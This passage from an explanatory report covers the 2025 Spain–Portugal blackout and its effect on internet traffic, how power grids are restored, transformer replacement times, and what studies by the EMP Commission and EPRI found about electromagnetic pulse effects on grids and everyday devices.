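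Internet traffic gives a rough measure of the combined effect across a region. In Portugal, traffic to Cloudflare halved as soon as the power failed and was about 90 percent below the previous week's level within five hours. In Spain, the drop was around 60 percent at first and later about 80 percent. *Sin Luz, Sin Internet* (Belson, 2025), which also uses Cloudflare data, reports that Spanish traffic fell by 66 percent in the first half hour and was down 75 percent at its lowest point. The figures may differ because Cloudflare sometimes counts bytes and sometimes requests.

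The two-stage fall in traffic is consistent with how long the equipment could run without the grid. Desktops and home routers stopped first, and then batteries ran down in phones, laptops and mobile masts. In Lisbon and Porto, traffic fell sharply, recovered a little and then declined over several hours, while in more rural districts such as Beja and Bragança it dropped almost immediately to a very low level. Cloudflare does not explain the difference, but the cities may have had more backup power.

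The networks themselves held up far better than their customers' connections. Hohlfeld and colleagues found that traffic at four of the peninsula's largest internet exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another, fell by 33 to 70 percent within minutes, then settled at about its usual night-time level. In *How RIS Saw the Iberian Power Outage*, Aben and de Kock (2025) found no significant change in the connections their organisation, RIPE NCC, uses to monitor internet routing, including those in Spain and Portugal. Four hours into the blackout, only about 2.4 percent of Spain's older-style internet addresses had disappeared from the global network. More disappeared later in both countries, and Cloudflare suggests dwindling backup power as a possible cause in Portugal.

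Median download speeds on the remaining connections in Portugal fell from about 40 megabits per second to as little as 15, which is still enough for video. The disruption also reached Morocco, because Orange's network there depended on connections through Spain and Portugal. Traffic on that network dropped sharply about 90 minutes after the blackout began and later stopped completely.

None of these figures measures how many machines were running. Video makes up most internet traffic, so an 80 percent fall in volume does not mean that 80 percent of devices had stopped, and a program exchanging short text messages would barely register. A laptop running on its battery behind a dead router sends no traffic to the internet, so Cloudflare cannot distinguish it from one that is switched off. Amateur radio also shows that people can have electricity without internet access. Operators need only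 electricity to transmit, and in data that Hohlfeld and colleagues collected, some were back on the air before internet measurements showed any broad recovery. Traffic data also cannot show what was stored on the machines that had stopped.

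## How power is restored and how long it takes

How long machines stay off in a blackout depends mainly on how quickly engineers can restore power, unless a government tells them to wait. Restoration usually takes hours or days if the equipment is intact, but may take months after widespread damage.

### Restarting a dead grid

Engineers first find out what still works. Operators in the control room check readings from power stations and substations, and send crews to inspect anything that may be damaged. They also disconnect customers from the grid, because the demand of a whole city would overwhelm the first generator to start. If a substation has stopped sending data, the operators cannot tell whether it is broken or has only lost power, so someone has to drive there.

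Grid operators then attempt a black start. Most power stations need electricity before they can make any. A gas plant has to run pumps, fans and control systems, and a nuclear plant needs a dependable outside supply for its cooling before it can safely restart. A hydroelectric plant is much easier to start, since a battery or a small diesel engine can open the gates and the falling water then turns the turbines. Some gas plants also have equipment for starting without outside power. But plants seldom have to start this way, so a weak battery or a wrong setting may go unnoticed until a blackout.

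Once a plant is running, it energises a nearby line, sends power to other stations so they can start, and supplies a few customers. Engineers call this small live network an island. It is fragile, partly because a long high-voltage line with few customers tends to raise the voltage, and protective equipment may then disconnect the line or the generator.

The operators add customers in small blocks, raising the generators' output to match. A block that would hardly affect a national grid can black out an island. When demand suddenly exceeds supply by ΔP, the frequency f starts to fall at a rate of f × ΔP / (2 × H × S), where S is the generators' total capacity and H is the number of seconds for which their energy of motion could supply that full output. On an island with 500 megawatts of generators and an H of 4 seconds, connecting 25 megawatts of customers makes the frequency fall by about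 0.3 hertz per second. Britain's operator must normally keep the frequency within half a hertz of 50, and the island's would fall below that range in less than two seconds unless the generators responded in time. On a grid of 25,000 megawatts with the same H, the frequency would fall a fiftieth as fast.

Operators also have to guess how much each block will draw. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) describes cold load pickup, the extra demand that follows an outage. Refrigerators and heaters normally switch on and off at different times, but after some hours without power nearly all of them run at once, and motors draw a surge of current as they start. A block may therefore need much more electricity in the first minutes after power returns than it was using before the blackout.

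When two islands are large and steady enough, engineers join them. The frequency, voltage and timing of the alternating current must match closely on both sides. Otherwise, a large surge can damage generators or shut down both islands. Distribution companies then reconnect the remaining districts as supply allows.

A neighbouring grid that still has power makes almost every step of restoration easier. It can supply electricity within minutes, without waiting for a black-start plant, and its many generators hold the frequency steady while operators reconnect customers in larger blocks. A country or region has to rely on its own plants if it has no such connection or if its neighbours have also lost power, which is more likely in a wider blackout.

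### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian grid collapsed because its voltage rose too high. Voltage had been unsteady since about 10:30 that morning, and soon after noon power began to swing back and forth. Operators reduced the swings by switching in more lines and cutting exports to France, but these steps also raised the voltage. From 12:32:57, solar, wind and other plants in Spain disconnected to protect themselves. They had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher and caused more plants to disconnect. Within 21 seconds Spain had lost 2.5 gigawatts of generation, and by 12:33:24 the whole system had collapsed. Automatic load shedding could not stop the collapse because it corrects a shortage of power, not excess voltage.

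The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, found no single cause of the Iberian blackout. Many renewable plants had fixed settings that did not respond to voltage, some conventional plants did less to control voltage than the rules required, and operators had to switch some of the voltage-control equipment by hand. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that even many more heavy spinning generators would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe. Early commentary had often blamed a shortage of these generators. A Spanish government committee found no evidence of a cyberattack.

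In the 2025 blackout, Spain lost all 25,638 megawatts of its electricity demand and Portugal all 5,900 megawatts, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). But most of the equipment had switched itself off before it could be damaged, so engineers could start restoring power at once.

Spain restored power largely from its borders inward. A line from France was live again at 12:44 Spanish time, 11 minutes after the collapse, and the link to Morocco at 13:04 (ENTSO-E, 2025). At 13:07 operators reconnected the first Spanish customers, near the French border at Irún. They drew 31 megawatts, about a thousandth of what the country had lost. Meanwhile, hydroelectric plants were starting their own islands of powered grid, and eight were running in Spain by 15:30.

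Restoration was set back at 14:34, when the Moroccan link disconnected unexpectedly and engineers had to start the southern island again. The first gas-fired or other thermal unit joined the grid at 15:14, more than two and a half hours after the collapse. Between 17:49 and 19:53 operators joined the main islands to one another, which allowed more large plants to connect. The committee counted 13 thermal units on the grid at 21:20, 21 units at 23:32 and 31 units by 3:09 the next morning.

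Linnert and colleagues found that gas plants supplied much of the power during the restoration, raising their output from about 5 gigawatts before the blackout to about 12. France sent up to 2 gigawatts and Morocco 900 megawatts. The four nuclear units that had been running, with a combined output of nearly 3.4 gigawatts, did not help restore power. They had shut down safely, and emergency generators ran their cooling. All of Spain's nuclear plants had a secure outside power supply again by 14:46.

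Portugal had a harder start because its only neighbour, Spain, had also lost power. According to PAC World, a trade magazine for grid engineers, the Portuguese operator, REN, requested black starts at 12:35 and 12:43 from the two plants capable of them, the Castelo do Bode dam and the Tapada do Outeiro gas plant. The first attempts failed, and the plants did not have islands running until 16:11 and 17:26, roughly three and a half and five hours after the requests. REN then supplied customers around the plants before moving outward, giving priority to hospitals, security forces, water supply and transport. In *Power supply restored in northern Greater Porto and Santarém region* (2025), published while much of the country was still without power, REN said it had to proceed "very gradually and carefully" to keep the system stable.

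At 18:36 Spain energised a first line into Portugal, using power that had come from France. This gave the Portuguese grid the steady frequency of the European network and sped up its recovery. By 22:33 seven lines connected the two countries, although a faulty switch delayed an eighth until 02:37 the next morning. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 on 29 April, just under 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at about 04:00. Portugal finished first despite its late start, probably because it had less than a quarter as much demand to restore.

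Published figures for the length of the blackout differ because they measure different things. Once the transmission grid is energised, it can deliver power to a district, but the local company still has to reconnect customers. At 7:00, 0.05 percent of Spain's demand, or about 13 megawatts, was still not being met. Some distribution companies reported full restoration only around midday, and the committee treats supply as fully restored from 14:36, 26 hours after the collapse.

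Recovery could have been faster. The committee found that several Spanish plants required to start without outside power could not run stably, and joined only after power reached them from another electrical island. Some distribution companies could not control their substations remotely even after voltage returned, so they had to send staff. Sparsely populated areas took longer because they have more substations, farther apart, for the same amount of demand. Control centres also had trouble reaching their crews and, in at least one case, each other.

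The panel's coordinator, Klaus Kaschnitz, still judged the recovery "quite rapid". ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that he called for more black-start tests and for telecommunications that work for at least 24 hours in a widespread outage. Digital Substation, a trade site, reports that the tests are recommended every three years, or after significant changes to a plant's voltage control or protective equipment.

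Portugal has had two more black-start plants, Baixo Sabor and Alqueva, since the beginning of 2026. An official quoted by the news agency Lusa (2026) doubted that more such plants would be enough, because starting them still takes close coordination and the system could fail during the recovery.

### Hours, days and months

Blackouts elsewhere have lasted from half a day to most of a year. Much of the difference is due to the condition of the equipment.

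| Blackout | Extent | State of the grid | Time to restore power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | About 60 million people | Largely intact | About 18 hours for nearly all Spanish demand |
| Pakistan, January 2023 | Almost the whole country | Largely intact | 12 to 13 hours in most regions; up to 72 in some rural areas |
| North America, August 2003 | About 50 million people | Largely intact | Up to four days in parts of the United States |
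| Cuba, October 2024 | The whole country, about 10 million people | Old plants, short of fuel | About four days for most of the country |
| Venezuela, March 2019 | Most of the country | Poorly maintained | About a week in most areas |
| Puerto Rico, from September 2017 | The whole territory, about 1.5 million customers | Widespread storm damage | About 11 months for the last customers |

In the 2003 blackout, protective equipment disconnected lines and power stations across eight American states and Ontario before they could suffer much damage. Many places had power again within about a day, but the joint US–Canadian task force found that parts of the United States had none for four days and Ontario had rolling cuts for more than a week. Several of Ontario's nuclear units took days to return to service, so the grid was running again well before it could supply everyone.

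A restart can fail when a grid is already weak, as happened in Cuba and Venezuela. Cuba's grid collapsed on 18 October 2024 after its largest power station shut down, and it collapsed again several times over the next few days as engineers tried to restart it. The country had little fuel to spare and no connection to another country's grid. Venezuela depended heavily on one group of hydroelectric dams in the south-east, far from most customers, and several attempts to restore supply from there failed. Both countries took several times as long as Spain and Portugal to restore power, although neither had suffered destruction on the scale of a major hurricane.

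Hurricane Maria knocked down poles, towers and lines across Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, so even working power stations could not supply most customers. Crews had to rebuild the network street by street. After three months, a little over half of customers had power again. In August 2018, the public utility announced that it had restored power to everyone the storm had cut off.

Utilities can repair storm damage faster than that. Hurricane Irma had cut power to about 4.4 million customers of Florida's largest electricity company earlier that September, and the company reconnected nearly all of them within ten days. Florida's grid was stronger and suffered less damage. About 28,000 people worked on the repairs, many of them from other states who could arrive by road. Puerto Rico's utility was bankrupt, waited weeks to ask mainland utilities for help, and had to bring in crews and materials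 by sea or air.

If a government shut down a region's grid without damaging the equipment, it could restore power soon after the danger had passed. Local engineers who disobeyed the order could also bring some supply back early. Widespread damage would keep the grid down for longer, but the government could not end the blackout when it wanted to.

### Why large power transformers set the outer limit

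Hurricane Maria mostly destroyed poles, wires and small transformers, which factories make in large numbers. Large power transformers take much longer to replace. Manufacturers design each one for a particular place on the grid, with the voltages, capacity and dimensions needed there. Workers wind the copper coils partly by hand around a core of special steel, dry the insulation, fill the tank with oil and test the finished machine at high voltage. Relatively few factories in the world can build the largest units.

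The finished transformer may weigh 100 to 400 tons. Moving it can require a ship, a special rail car or a slow road trailer, and any bridges on the route must be able to bear the load. Crews then spend weeks assembling and testing it on site. Utilities keep some spares and have agreements to share them, but a spare helps only if its voltages and connections suit the substation where it will be installed.

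Waiting times for new power transformers have grown sharply. The US Department of Energy put the usual wait at 5 to 16 months in 2012. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that the wait averaged 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid. The IEA reported in February 2025 that some buyers of large power transformers were waiting up to four years. At the 128-week average, a transformer ordered in January 2026 would arrive in mid-2028. Manufacturers are building more capacity, but new American factories will take time to help. Siemens Energy plans to start making large units in North Carolina in 2027, and Hitachi Energy expects to open a plant in Virginia in 2028.

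Losing some transformers would not necessarily leave a region without power for two or more years. Much of the wait for a new transformer is a queue for factory space, and in an emergency governments could move urgent orders to the front, though factories would still need months to build each one. The 2012 figures, which predate the present shortage, may be a better guide to how quickly a high-priority order could arrive.

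Operators can also route power around a missing transformer. A fire at a west London substation destroyed one in March 2025 and closed Heathrow Airport for most of a day, but most of the homes and businesses that lost power had it back within hours. Temporary units can replace some lost transformers. In a 2012 trial for the US Department of Homeland Security, crews moved a specially designed emergency transformer from St. Louis to Houston and had it running in less than a week. Ukraine has used repairs, spares and donated equipment to keep the power on in much of the country despite repeated attacks on substations.

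Lead times for new transformers matter most when a region loses many at once. Spares run out, the surviving lines cannot carry all the power, and every utility needs replacements from the same factories. Even then, the region would probably have partial power with long rationing, with some districts reconnected early and others waiting for a new transformer. How many transformers an electromagnetic pulse would damage is disputed.

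### When fuel, communications and staff fail together

Recovery plans tend to assume that the services around the grid still work. In a long regional blackout, those services would start to fail too, and each failure would make the others harder to repair.

A long blackout can cut off the fuel that black-start plants need. Gas may stop flowing, and diesel reaches generators through depots that need power to load their tankers. Cold weather can disable the gas supply and the power stations at the same time. Federal regulators and NERC later found that, during the Texas freeze of February 2021, more than four-fifths of the state's black-start units had an outage, lost output or failed to start at some point. The Texas grid did not collapse completely, but if it had, some of the plants needed to restart it might not have been available.

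Restoring power also depends on communications that themselves need power. Grid companies have their own networks with backup power, but crews in the field often rely on ordinary mobile phones, which lose their signal as the masts' batteries run down. Substations also need batteries to operate their switches and send readings. Spain had restored about half of its demand before these problems could get much worse. After several days without power, more substations would be dead, and engineers would have fewer ways to find out which ones. In April 2026 a Portuguese parliamentary group recommended that critical infrastructure be able to run for at least 72 hours on its own energy, according to Lusa's *Working group calls for 72-hour energy autonomy after a blackout* (2026). A three-day reserve would have lasted several times longer than the Iberian blackout, but not as long as the one in Venezuela.

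Staff are hard to replace at short notice. Utilities employ enough people for ordinary faults and borrow crews from their neighbours after a disaster, which works only when the neighbours can spare them. When remote control fails, the same workers must also travel between substations on streets without working traffic lights. In a long outage they would need food, water and fuel for their vehicles, and many would have families at home without power.

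A government planning a deliberate shutdown could reduce these difficulties by filling fuel tanks, stationing crews at substations and asking neighbouring countries to stand ready before it gave the order. But to be confident of restarting the grid after a week or a month, it would have to keep supplying electricity to control centres, communications, fuel depots and black-start plants throughout, which would leave the computers at those sites running.

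## What an electromagnetic pulse does to a power grid

A government that switches off its own grid knows what condition the equipment is in and can prepare for the restart. After a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), crews would have to inspect the equipment to find out what still worked. According to the main American studies, a pulse could black out a region the size of several states. Their estimates of how much equipment it would break differ, so their estimates of how long the power would be off range from days to more than a year.

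### Three pulses from one explosion

The first part of the pulse, E1, begins when gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules high in the atmosphere. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off an intense burst of radio energy. Later gamma rays and neutrons produce the weaker E2. E3 arises when the expanding fireball and rising layers of heated, electrically charged upper atmosphere distort the Earth's magnetic field. The changing field drives slowly varying currents through long conductors on the ground.

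The figures in the table come from the EMP Commission's *Assessing the Threat from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (2017) and EPRI's *Assessment and Mitigation of High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Impacts on Distribution Systems*. The US Congress set up the EMP Commission to study the threat. EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, is a non-profit research organisation whose members are mostly utilities.

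| Part | Duration | Peak electric field at the ground | What it resembles | Main concern for the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | A few hundred nanoseconds (billionths of a second) | Tens of thousands of volts per metre | The fast surges that switching causes in electrical equipment, but much stronger | Electronics, and insulators on local lines |
| E2 | From a microsecond to about ten milliseconds | About 100 volts per metre | A nearby lightning strike | Little for the transmission grid; uncertain for local lines |
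| E3 | From a second to several minutes | Tens of volts per kilometre | A severe solar storm, but stronger and shorter | Transformers and grid voltage |

Long conductors collect more energy from both E1 and E3, but for different reasons. During E1, a cable acts as an antenna and delivers a surge to the equipment at its end. In tests and calculations for the EMP Commission's *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008), the surge grew roughly in proportion to the cable's length, and the long exposed cables at substations could pick up more than 20,000 volts. The surge stops growing this way on very long lines because radio waves travel only about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and E1 is over too soon for the far end to add much.

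E3's field is roughly a million times weaker than E1's, but it lasts long enough to act on the whole length of a line. A field of E volts per kilometre along a line of L kilometres produces a voltage of E × L, and the current is that voltage divided by the resistance of the circuit. At 35 volts per kilometre, a 200-kilometre line gains 7,000 volts. If the circuit, including the return path through the ground, has a resistance of 10 ohms, 700 amperes will flow. The same field adds less than a tenth of a volt to a laptop's two-metre power cord, so E3 threatens the grid rather than small devices.

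The current from E3 harms the grid through its transformers. A transformer has coils around a steel core, and the core's magnetism normally reverses many times a second with the alternating current. The E3 current is almost steady by comparison, and it pushes the core's magnetism off centre. For part of each cycle, the steel is then magnetised as far as it can be, which is called saturation. A saturated transformer draws much more current, distorts the flow of electricity and heats up.

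The extra current lowers the voltage nearby, and if many transformers saturate at once, the voltage of a whole region can collapse within a minute or two, causing a blackout that may leave most equipment intact. The heat can also ruin transformers, though more slowly, and replacing them can take years.

The best real-world evidence about E3 comes from the solar storm of 13 March 1989. The EMP Commission's 2008 report describes how distorted currents shut down seven voltage-control devices in Quebec. The province's grid collapsed less than 90 seconds after the first one failed. About 6 million people lost power for several hours, and a million were still without it nine hours later. The storm also ruined a large transformer at a nuclear plant in New Jersey and damaged two in southern England.

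Solar storms are an imperfect guide to the effects of E3. Horton, who leads EPRI's research on the subject, told federal regulators that E3 can be much stronger than a severe storm but lasts only a few minutes, while a storm can last for days (Horton, 2020). The stronger field makes voltage collapse more likely, but its short duration gives transformers less time to overheat.

### What happened on the ground in 1962

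In 1962, the American high-altitude nuclear test Starfish Prime, far out over the Pacific, knocked out 36 strings of streetlights in Hawaii and set off burglar alarms, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*. Most of the islands' lights stayed on. Soviet high-altitude nuclear tests over Kazakhstan in 1961 and 1962 reportedly damaged communications, power supplies and safety devices. Russian scientists later described blown fuses along a telephone line several hundred kilometres long.

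These events prove that a pulse can disable equipment at a great distance, but they are a poor guide to what would happen now. Hawaii's islands had only short power lines, so E3 could induce little current in them. The grids of 1962 also contained hardly any of the microelectronics that control today's. Their protective relays, the devices that detect a fault and signal a circuit breaker to disconnect the line, had moving parts. The EMP Commission later tested relays like these and could not upset them at any level it tried. In 2008 about half the relays in use were still of this type, but utilities were gradually replacing them with electronic ones.

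Some changes since 1962 have made the grid less vulnerable. Fibre-optic cables do not pick up surges as metal ones do, and modern equipment must meet standards for resisting ordinary electrical interference. In the Commission's tests, nearly all the electronics performed as well as their makers claimed, but E1 can cause larger surges than those standards cover.

The Soviet tests also left measurements, but the available records from two of the tests show changes in the magnetic field, not the electric field that drives current through a power line. The Commission's experts calculated the electric field from these records using assumptions about how well the ground conducts electricity. They then raised the result to a peak of 66 volts per kilometre because the instruments had not been where the field was strongest. Adjusting for the latitude of the southern United States increased it to 85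 volts per kilometre. The Commission recommended this figure as a reasonable upper value for protecting the grid, and it became one of the most disputed numbers in the debate.

### The EMP Commission's case for a long blackout

Congress created the EMP Commission in 2001 and revived it twice. The Commission published an overview in 2004 and its detailed argument about the grid in 2008. It expected E1 to disable relays, control systems and communications across the exposed area at the same moment, and to send arcs of current across the insulators on local lines, cutting off their customers. It judged that suddenly losing even 1 percent of demand could bring a grid down, and that losing more than 10 percent very likely would. It thought a pulse would likely cause a loss of more than 10 percent.

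E3 would then reach transformers whose relays might no longer protect them. The Commission concluded that the grid in the affected area would collapse "with near certainty". It expected recovery to be slow because E1 might also have damaged the electronics of black-start plants, neighbouring grids might be down too, and operators would have false readings or none. It estimated that restoring even reduced service could take many weeks, possibly months, and perhaps more than a year in some places.

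The Commission based part of its assessment on experiments. It exposed four industrial control systems to a simulated pulse, and at times all four were affected. One display showed a switch as on after someone had turned it off. In separate tests, engineers sent surges directly into cables. Electronic relays withstood the surges better than any other electronic equipment, though they still malfunctioned at higher levels. The Commission usually tested only one or two samples of each type, from one or two makers, so its results are better evidence of what can fail than of how often it would fail.

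The Commission had much less evidence for its estimate of recovery time. NERC, the grid reliability body, told it that no existing model could predict with confidence what would happen when so many parts of a grid failed together, so the Commission relied on expert judgment. In 2017 it went further, writing that a nationwide blackout "could plausibly last a year or longer" and kill a large fraction of Americans. It cited a report about damage to satellites as its example for the duration.

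The same 2017 report gives a reason to distrust expert judgment on this subject. In a US military programme of the early 1990s, specialists predicted which systems would fail in pulse tests and sealed their answers in envelopes. Their predictions were no better than chance, with both false alarms and missed failures, and their estimates of the surges were off by as much as 30 decibels, or a factor of about 30. The Commission cited this to argue for testing large transformers until they failed. The argument is good, but the same evidence weakens the Commission's own forecast of a year-long blackout.

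### What the Electric Power Research Institute found

In 2016, EPRI began a three-year study with more than 60 American utilities, looking first at how heat would affect transformers. EPRI (2017) reported in February that E3 from a single explosion could drive significant currents through tens of thousands of large transformers but would put only a limited number at risk. The windings and metal parts of a large transformer warm up slowly, and E3 ends before most transformers get hot enough to fail.

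EPRI's *Magnetohydrodynamic Electromagnetic Pulse Assessment of the Continental U.S. Electric Grid* (December 2017) simulated how grid voltage would respond in 11 cases, each with one explosion, over 112 seconds. In five cases, the simulation broke down in a way that indicates a voltage collapse, probably over several states or more. Two others showed a risk of collapse in an area about the size of one state or smaller. All 11 cases involved large losses of generation and demand, but none produced a nationwide collapse. The simulations left out damage from E1, so they probably understate the risk.

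EPRI added E1 in the final study of April 2019. Engineers used computer models to estimate the surges that relays would receive, then tested real relays by exposing some directly to the pulse's field and sending surges into the cables of others. Horton (2019), in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research*, says that relays resisted the direct field better than expected but failed at lower cable voltages than expected. The cables also picked up higher voltages than expected. A relay may therefore survive direct exposure to the pulse but fail from the surge in its cables.

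The team estimated that a moderately strong E1 would disrupt or damage relays at about 5 percent of the points where transmission lines end, and a more severe one at about 15 percent. EPRI (2019) concluded that E1 and E3 together could cause a regional blackout but not a nationwide one, and found no support for a nationwide blackout lasting many months or years. It also concluded that damage to large transformers would be minimal. EEI's *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security*, a briefing by the trade association for investor-owned utilities, lists between 3 and 21 large transformers as at risk.

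EPRI expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts "provided that mitigations specific to the initial pulse are deployed", a condition that news coverage tended to omit. These mitigations include shielded cables and surge protectors, which most substations did not have. In a presentation later that year, EPRI (2019) described field trials of such equipment at 19 of the country's tens of thousands of substations. In 2021, EPRI wrote that, for the grid as it stood, a regional collapse "with impeded system recovery" was possible.

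### Disagreements about data

The sharpest reply to EPRI's study came in August 2019 from the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of military, government, academic and industry specialists. Nearly 200 of them had met that spring and begun reviewing the study, according to OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019). The task force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* praises EPRI's relay tests but warns policymakers against relying on the study's conclusions.

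Further tests could settle some of the objections. In the EMP Commission's tests in the early 2000s, relays began to malfunction when surges of 3,000 to 5,000 volts entered their cables. In EPRI's tests, relays malfunctioned at 15,000 to 80,000 volts. If the lower figures are right, EPRI may have greatly underestimated the number of relays that would fail. EPRI did not publish the makes and models it tested, so outsiders cannot tell whether the results differ because of the relays or the test methods. The two sets of tests were more than 15 years apart, and newer relays may be tougher.

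Transformers are even harder to test. According to *Modeling Failure of Electrical Transformers due to Effects of a HEMP Event* (2020), from the government's Sandia National Laboratories, they come in too many designs and cost too much for direct tests to establish how vulnerable they are. Researchers instead test materials and components and use the results in models. In separate slides on transformer failure, Sandia also cautions that the voltage a pulse produces in a line depends on many variables that are often not precisely known.

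In 2019 EPRI calculated heating with five transformer models. Its *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022) used 89, and the number of transformers at risk in the worst case rose to 49. Nearly all of the increase came from a single design, and without it the result was similar to that of 2019. EPRI still considered the immediate failure of hundreds of large transformers unlikely, but did not study what losing 49 would do to the grid. In 2008 the EMP Commission put the world's annual production of transformers for the highest-voltage lines at fewer than 100. If most of the 49 were of that class, replacing them would have taken about half a year of the world's output at that time.

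There is also too little evidence about how a grid behaves when many relays fail at once. The Task Force considered EPRI much too optimistic about this. EPRI's simulations of the grid covering the eastern United States predicted a loss of 27,870 megawatts of demand, about 40 percent of the loss in the blackout of August 2003. But the 2003 blackout began with a few lines touching trees, while a pulse would cause faults at thousands of places. The comparison is a good reason to worry that a blackout would spread widely, but it is weaker evidence that one would last long, since most areas had power again within a day or two in 2003. EPRI called its finding that E1 alone would not black out a whole grid "not conclusive", because nobody knows how damaged relays would behave.

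### Disagreements about the scenario

Other objections concern which attack to assume, which equipment tests cannot settle. EPRI modelled one explosion, but the Task Force thought an enemy might use several, which could also damage replacement equipment. It also argued that EPRI had assumed weaker fields than an enemy could produce, even though published information described stronger ones.

For E3, EPRI used a peak of 35 volts per kilometre, from a model by Los Alamos National Laboratory, a government nuclear weapons laboratory. The EMP Commission used 85, partly because it worked from the Soviet measurements. The gap also reflects a difference in purpose, since an engineer designing protection wants a severe case with a margin of safety, while someone forecasting the result of an attack wants a likely one. The Task Force accused EPRI of calling its assumptions "conservative" when they were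 not severe enough to be called that.

In January 2021, the US Department of Energy issued figures of 25 volts per kilometre for existing threats and 50 for possible future ones, both well below 85. In its 2022 update, EPRI found that a field of 50 volts per kilometre put only 8 transformers at risk in the worst case, compared with 49 under the Los Alamos field, which peaks at 35. The Los Alamos field covers a much larger area, and its direction and strength at each place change over time. The department's memo gave no geographical pattern, so EPRI had used one from the EMP Commission, in which the peak covers a small area. Arguments over whether the peak is 35 or 85 may therefore have given it too much weight.

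A modest change in the assumed strength of E1 also makes a large difference to the number of failures. Doubling the peak field from 25,000 volts per metre in EPRI's moderate case to 50,000 in its severe case tripled the share of line ends affected. The EMP Commission's rough rule was that doubling the field would increase damage about tenfold, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing.

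### What the studies left out

The Task Force's most persuasive objection is that EPRI drew a conclusion about nationwide blackouts after studying only the transmission grid. Failures in power stations, local distribution networks, gas pipelines or communications can also start or prolong a blackout. EPRI did not dispute this. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, Horton said "we don't want people to conclude that EPRI has solved the HEMP problem", since a pulse "would hit everything".

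Later research has begun to fill these gaps. By July 2021, EPRI's preliminary work on distribution suggested that E1 could cause widespread damage to electronics and insulation in local networks, much as the EMP Commission had argued in 2008. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Study probes risks to power plants from electromagnetic pulse* describes a project on power stations, and Sandia Lab News (2024) reports that researchers had helped assess electric utilities' communications equipment. But the large Sandia project summarised in *Electromagnetic Pulse Resilient Electric Grid for National Security* (Guttromson, Lawton and colleagues, 2020) again dealt mainly with the transmission grid, and none of this work tested the whole system.

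Solar farms, batteries and other recent additions to the grid connect through power electronics, so results from older equipment may not apply to them. The Congressional Research Service (2022), which advises Congress, called the resilience of new technologies an emerging concern and suggested that better information sharing between military and civilian researchers could close some gaps.

Both sides have interests in the outcome. Utilities help fund EPRI and would have to install any protection that regulators required. Some Task Force members accused EPRI of providing plausible scientific reasons for policies the industry prefers. The Task Force urged the government to treat the EMP Commission's reports as the most accurate assessment available, even though the reports' forecast of recovery times rests on judgment. Campaigners continue to press for protection, and Secure the Grid's *Speed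 to Power on a Firm Foundation* (2025) includes drafts of an emergency order and a law to protect transformers.

EPRI probably has the stronger evidence on transformers, since it calculated their heating under several assumed fields and never found hundreds of them at risk. Its critics have a stronger case on recovery, which also depends on power stations, local networks and communications that EPRI had not studied. Both sides' findings are consistent with a regional blackout lasting days or weeks. A year-long nationwide blackout is possible only because nobody has ruled it out.

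All of these studies assume an enemy attack, after which engineers would be trying to restore power. A government that set off a pulse over its own territory to stop computers would face the same uncertainty, with less justification for accepting it. Even a blackout is not assured, since six of EPRI's 11 simulations of E3 showed no clear regional collapse. The effects could also spread beyond the region. One of EPRI's cases disturbed two of the country's three main grids, and the EMP Commission warned that a collapse could spread to areas the pulse had never reached.

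## What tests show about computers, phones and vehicles

A pulse that blacks out a region might leave most of its phones and computers working or ruin many of them. The grid studies don't show which, because they deal mainly with relays and transformers. Engineers have tested ordinary devices with artificial pulses, but the published tests are few and mostly old. Several used microwaves, which affect small devices differently from E1, the fast first part of a high-altitude pulse.

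### Upset and damage

Restarting a device clears an upset, but damage needs a repair, and both vary widely in severity. *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010) includes photographs of a resistor exploding during a test and of scorch marks where a capacitor used to be. A pulse can also break a tiny wire inside a chip without leaving a visible trace.

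An upset may be a momentary glitch, or it may freeze the machine until someone restarts it. The distinction between upset and damage is less clear if the pulse changes stored data, because the machine may restart normally but with a faulty program. An upset can also cause damage later. Savage and colleagues give the example of a malfunctioning controller that heats an empty boiler.

The effects on a single device can range from a brief malfunction to damage. The EMP Commission tested one traffic-light controller of a type then used at about 80 percent of American intersections with signals. Weaker pulses made the light skip yellow, but it recovered after one cycle. Stronger ones changed its timing, kept a side street on red or set all the lights flashing. The engineers had to replace several circuit cards to continue the tests. The controller never showed green in conflicting directions.

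### Why the same pulse spares one device and ruins another

E1 creates a voltage of roughly E × L × cos θ in a short wire, where E is the electric field strength, L is the wire's length and θ is the angle between the field and the wire. In an example from Savage and colleagues, a field of 50,000 volts per metre produces about 5,000 volts in a 10-centimetre wire, while computer chips run on a few volts or less.

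A computer's exposure therefore depends heavily on its cables. The EMP Commission modelled an office network with four cables running from a router to personal computers. It estimated that a 200-foot cable would carry about seven times the surge its engineers had measured on a 25-foot one. A desktop computer with a power lead and a long network cable is much more exposed than a laptop running on battery and Wi-Fi.

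The voltage also depends on the wire's angle to the field. A wire at 60 degrees picks up half as much as one parallel to the field, and a wire at right angles picks up almost none. Identical computers in the same room can therefore receive different surges if their cables run in different directions.

A closed metal case keeps most of the field out, but few devices have one. Energy leaks in through vents, screens and the seams between metal plates, and a cable can carry a surge inside. Many phones and laptops have thin metal covers over some of their chips to stop the parts from interfering with each other, and these probably give some protection.

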